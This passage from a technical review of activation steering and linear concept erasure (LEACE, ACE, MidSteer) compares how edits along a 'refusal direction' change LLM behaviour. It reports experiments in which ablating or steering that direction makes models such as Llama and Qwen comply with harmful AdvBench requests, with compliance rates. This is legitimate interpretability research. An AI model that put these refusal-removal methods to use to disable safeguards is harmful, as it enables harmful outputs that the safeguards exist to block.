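LEACE-Switch requires every example to belong to one of the two concepts, and it always works in both directions. An edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer removes both restrictions by using a separate label for each concept. Let c₁ be the covariance between the activations and the source label Z₁, and c₂ the covariance with the target label Z₂. The requirement is now

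Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the optimal edit simplifies to

MidSteer(v) = v + (c₂ − c₁) [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ)] / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

The fraction measures the amount of the source concept as LEACE would, and the edit replaces that amount with an equal amount of the target concept. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE, and setting it to −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch. The method cannot work if c₁ is zero, so the source concept must be linearly detectable at the chosen layer.

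ACE aims to standardize steering by giving every activation the same level of the target concept. With MidSteer, an activation with twice the usual amount of the source concept ends up with twice the usual amount of the target. MidSteer's requirement also doesn't protect prompts that are already about the target. The formula leaves their average unchanged only if c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₂ is zero, which depends on the pair of concepts.

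This protection worked well in the image tests. Gaintseva and colleagues changed horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL and scored the results with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. On prompts for horses, a reflection across the plane perpendicular to r, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all raised the motorcycle score from 49 to about 69. On prompts for motorcycles, the reflection and LEACE-Switch cut that score from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

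The language model results are harder to square with the theory. In Llama 2 7B, Gaintseva and colleagues multiplied the correction by a strength β, where β = 1 is the value that the MidSteer theorem prescribes. GPT-4o-mini then rated the text from 0 to 10 for each concept:

| MidSteer strength | Horse prompts: horse score | Horse prompts: motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle score |
|---|---|---|---|
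| No edit | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| β = 1 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| β = 2 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| β = 3 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The prescribed strength had almost no effect, and the model switched concepts only when the edit was much stronger. Erasure followed the same pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, LEACE at β = 1 reduced the horse score only from 8.6 to 8.5. At β = 3, the horse score fell to 0.2, but the cow score on prompts about cows also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3.

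One possible reason is that Gaintseva and colleagues edited the output of each attention step, so information about horses could still travel through the rest of the residual stream. Marshall and colleagues edited the entire stream at one layer, so nothing could bypass the edit. Satisfying the covariance condition at the edited points was not enough to change what the model wrote.

MidSteer's advantage also varied between models when the goal was to replace toxicity with helpfulness. In Llama 2 7B, at β = 5, it reduced the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch, and the helpfulness score stayed the same. In Qwen 2.5 14B, LEACE-Switch reduced toxicity more at the same strength, from 0.265 to 0.244, compared with 0.256 for MidSteer.

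## What the evidence says about linear and affine structure

The claim that refusal is an affine function can't be literally true of how often a model refuses, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A more careful version is that an affine measurement of the activation determines how likely the model is to refuse. In ACE, that measurement is

α(v) = r · (v − r⁻) / (r · r)

This is right only if three premises are true, and each can fail without the others. First, the direction r must correspond to refusal itself rather than to something that usually accompanies it. Second, the zero vector must not be a neutral point, since otherwise the constant term would be unnecessary. Third, setting the coordinate along r must determine whether the model refuses, whatever else the activation contains.

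### The 2024 experiments

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of requests that chat models should refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They edited the output of a single layer at every token and chose the layer by reading the steered text. The best layers were near the middle of the network. Editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

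Llama 3 70B Instruct judged whether the model was refusing, answering yes or no after being given five worked examples. It did not judge whether the reply made sense, so a garbled reply could count as a non-refusal.

The main results are plots of refusal probability against α, with one curve for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. If α fully controlled refusal, the two curves would coincide. In Llama 3 8B, with the edit at layer 15, ACE brought them closer together than CAA did, but Marshall and colleagues called the control nearly perfect only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. ACE also improved on CAA in the other models, although in some of them no method fully controlled refusal. Most of these results appear only as plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

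### Whether r tracks refusal

Steering along r changes how often models refuse, so r has some causal connection with refusal. But the labels describe the prompts, so r could be a direction for harmfulness, which refusal depends on.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *COSMIC* that helps to separate the two. COSMIC is a method for choosing the layer and token position for r from the model's activations alone. To test it, they instructed models to refuse every request, then computed r from harmful and harmless prompts as usual. The two groups of prompts still differed in harmfulness, but the models refused both.

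After ablation along the new r, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 78 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 83 per cent when r came from ordinary responses. In Qwen2.5 72B, compliance fell from 89 to 17 per cent. A contrast in harmfulness was therefore enough to find a working direction in Llama but not in Qwen. Even the Llama result is not conclusive, since a model told to refuse may still represent which requests it would normally have refused.

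There is also evidence that r contains more than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues trained refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their objective rewarded a direction for controlling refusal and penalised it for changing the answers to harmless prompts. They measured side effects on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating r lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced this damage by 40 per cent on average. These results are compatible with Belrose's argument that r is the safest choice when nobody knows the model's own direction, since the safest choice is not necessarily the most precise one.

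### Whether zero is a neutral point

The choice of origin has no effect on additive edits. Suppose we describe every activation in new coordinates, u = v + c, where c is a fixed vector. The difference in means stays the same, so CAA adds the same αr in either description. Ablation does depend on the coordinates. If we ablate in the new ones and then translate back, the result is

v′ = v − proj(v) − proj(c)

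In the toy data, with c = (−6, 0), ablation now moves (9, 5) to (6, 5) instead of (0, 5), which matches ACE at α = 0. ACE gives the same result in every coordinate system because r⁻ shifts with everything else. The distinction between linear and affine therefore matters only for edits that set a value, and the success of CAA doesn't support either view.

However, the zero vector has a special role in the computation because most current models rescale an activation according to its size before a layer processes it. This does not imply that refusal is absent at zero.

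The clearest evidence against zero as a neutral point comes from Hermes Eagle, an RWKV v5 recurrent network. When Marshall and colleagues ablated r, the model answered a test prompt with a string of numbers and word fragments. With ACE at α = 0, it wrote coherent text. The two edits differ only by proj(r⁻). The researchers also inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

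This supports the constant term but is weaker evidence about refusal in particular. Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction might make a model's text incoherent. A useful control would be to move them the same distance along an unrelated direction and check whether the text also becomes incoherent.

Earlier work on recurrent networks fits this account. Paulo and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter RWKV v5 model by adding vectors, with multipliers from −3 to 3, and measured the effect on multiple-choice questions. For refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the effects were smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent across layers, for both positive and negative multipliers. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the model by adding a vector to its recurrent state, though combining the two methods helped only slightly.

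So this type of network kept working after additions along a concept direction, which do not depend on the origin, but broke under ablation to zero. The comparison is only suggestive, because Paulo and colleagues computed their vectors at the answer letter of a multiple-choice question rather than at the end of a request.

If the constant term mattered in every model, ACE should usually beat ablation. Siu and colleagues ran both on the same models, with 512 harmful and 512 harmless test prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged compliance, and a search for stock phrases identified refusals:

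| Model | Complied with harmful prompts: ablation | Complied with harmful prompts: ACE, α = 0 | Refused harmless prompts: adding r | Refused harmless prompts: ACE, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 78% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 81% | 76% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 53% | 3% | 76% |

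For these figures, r came from ordinary responses, but the layer and token position were chosen using prompts that included an instruction to refuse everything. Without that instruction, the ACE results were the same. The other results changed by at most six percentage points, except when r was added to Llama 3.1 70B, where refusals rose by 24 points.

Ablation removed refusal more often in three models and ACE in the other three. Siu and colleagues suggest that models may represent refusal in structurally different ways, some closer to linear and others closer to affine. Their comparison can't establish this, because they ablated at every layer but applied ACE at only one. Ablation may have done better in three models simply because it intervened many more times. The two methods also often used different layers and token positions for r.

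The two columns on harmless prompts are not evidence about the origin, since one of the methods there is plain addition. The Gemma 2 27B result should also be treated with caution, because Siu and colleagues elsewhere list that model as one in which ACE could not remove refusal. A controlled test would keep r, the layer and the tokens fixed and vary only the term proj(r⁻).

Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that shifting the origin can still disturb ordinary answers when r overlaps the activations' shared mean.

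### Whether one coordinate fixes the behaviour

After ACE, every activation at the edited layer has the same component along r. If that component alone determined refusal, the refusal curves for harmful and harmless prompts would coincide at every α. In Llama 3 8B, they nearly met only when the edit went past the class means by half the distance between them. The component along r therefore does not determine refusal by itself in this model, though it clearly has a strong influence. Where the curves nearly met, the edit may have been strong enough to overwhelm other differences between the prompts.

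ACE equalises the class means on the fitting data, so the theorem behind LEACE implies that no linear readout can differ between the classes on average over that data. The remaining gap must come from nonlinear processing, from test prompts that differ from the fitting data, or from token positions where ACE did not equalise the means.

Token position is a plausible cause, because the class means come from the last token of the prompt but ACE edits every token. At the tokens of the request, harmful and harmless prompts may differ in directions that the edit doesn't change, and later layers can use information from those tokens through attention. Computing separate means for different positions would test this.

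Refusal may also depend on more than one coordinate. Wollschläger and colleagues extended their search from single directions to cones, which contain every combination of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. They trained the basis vectors so that every direction inside the cone would control refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model). But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cones worked poorly.

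Directions at right angles can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to r and found that ablating r made the activations point less strongly along the new direction in later layers. Ablating the new direction had the same effect on r. They then set a stricter condition, called representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still influenced refusal, though the effect declined as they added more directions.

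These results show that several directions can control refusal. They are weaker evidence that a model normally uses all of them, because gradient descent may find directions that ordinary prompts rarely affect. However, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that optimised text in the prompt can change how strongly one of the independent directions appears.

Siu and colleagues found another departure from the simple picture in models with little or no tendency left to refuse. Steering with ACE at α = 1 reduced compliance with harmful prompts by 10 to 20 per cent, but higher values did not reliably reduce it further. In a version of Gemma 2 9B whose refusals they had already suppressed, α = 2 and α = 3 led to more compliance than no steering. They conclude that either refusal is not a simple linear or affine function, or r does not capture its structure. Both values lie well beyond r⁺, where ordinary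 activations are probably rare, so this result is weaker evidence against the affine claim than the gap between the curves in Llama 3 8B.

The evidence above concerns only one behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark with 18 datasets, compares ACE with four other methods on refusal and on behaviours such as bias and hallucination. Which method worked best depended on the combination of model and behaviour. Ablation along r was consistently effective, but every method had substantial side effects on behaviours it was not supposed to change. As in COSMIC, ablation was applied at all layers and ACE at only one.

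Other work supports setting a value instead of always adding the same vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests two methods that compare activations with a classifier's decision boundary and edit only the tokens that fall below a threshold. In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, these methods and uniform addition all restored much of the desired behaviour, but the selective methods preserved general capabilities better. Part of that advantage may come from leaving many tokens unedited.

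### Why LEACE did not improve ACE

In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues replaced ACE's orthogonal projection with LEACE, and standardization often got worse. This is surprising because LEACE is the better eraser by the standard of its own theory. Marshall and colleagues give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Marshall and his coauthors suggest that flawed steering vectors or incomplete erasure by ablation may explain why ACE's control is imperfect in general, and they leave open whether refusal requires nonlinear erasure. None of this explains why LEACE should do worse than a simpler projection. Both methods neutralise the span of r, which EleutherAI showed is all that linear erasure requires, but LEACE preserves some variation along r.

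One possible explanation is that LEACE had too few examples to estimate its covariance matrix. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions, while an activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a linear formula can usually fit every training label exactly. The fraction in the LEACE formula then equals Z − p on the training examples, and the edit becomes

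x + (p − Z) r

This is the same as Oracle LEACE. It shifts every example in a class by the same amount, so it preserves the variation along r within each class, which a standardized method needs to remove. The fraction could be quite different on new prompts. He and colleagues showed that, when the concept's signal is strong, the squared difference in means that LEACE leaves on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. ACE requires only two averages, so a small sample should affect it less.

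Alternatively, the model may encode part of refusal nonlinearly. Neither method would remove that part, and the extra variation LEACE preserves might help later layers recover it.

The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the one the model uses. The toy data show how this could make standardization worse. Suppose later layers respond only to the first coordinate, so the activations (9, 5) and (9, −1) produce the same level of refusal before any edit. Because LEACE uses the second coordinate to predict the first, it moves them to (9.5, 5) and (6.5, −1), introducing a difference that was not there before. ACE at any fixed α would keep their refusal levels equal.

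Marshall and colleagues tested none of these explanations. Repeating the comparison with increasing numbers of examples would show whether estimation error is the cause. If LEACE still did worse with plenty of data, a mismatch between what can be read from the model's activations and what the model uses would be a more likely explanation.

### Information that survives linear erasure

Later studies make it more plausible that nonlinear information plays a part. In a study of image models, He and colleagues measured how well a classifier could still detect an erased attribute within groups of images that shared another label. They used AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, the average AUROC over 85 pairs of facial attributes was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model.

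Most of this came from small neural networks. With the image model CLIP, a linear classifier reached only 0.579. Neural networks still scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the whole population, without grouping the images, compared with 0.538 to 0.554 for linear classifiers.

The pattern was similar for chest X-rays. He and colleagues erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, then tried to detect the tube separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The AUROC for detecting the tube fell from 0.870 to 0.771, and for linear classifiers alone from 0.822 to 0.606. Erasure also made linear classifiers worse at diagnosing the collapsed lung, with AUROC dropping from 0.907 to 0.731, while neural networks lost only about 0.02.

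d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do interpretability research, asked its agents to invent erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints as existing methods. Some of these algorithms were better than LEACE at preventing nonlinear probes from recovering the erased concept, and their edits were no less precise.

The layers after an edit are also nonlinear, so they could in principle recover what these classifiers recover. But the classifiers were trained to find an attribute, and a frozen language model may never have learned to detect it. In an informal test of what a model actually uses, a reader of the post by d_model removed the difference in means for two structural classes from ESM-2, a protein model, and found that the model still relied on the shape of each class. An edit that also targeted this shape reduced the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2 per cent.
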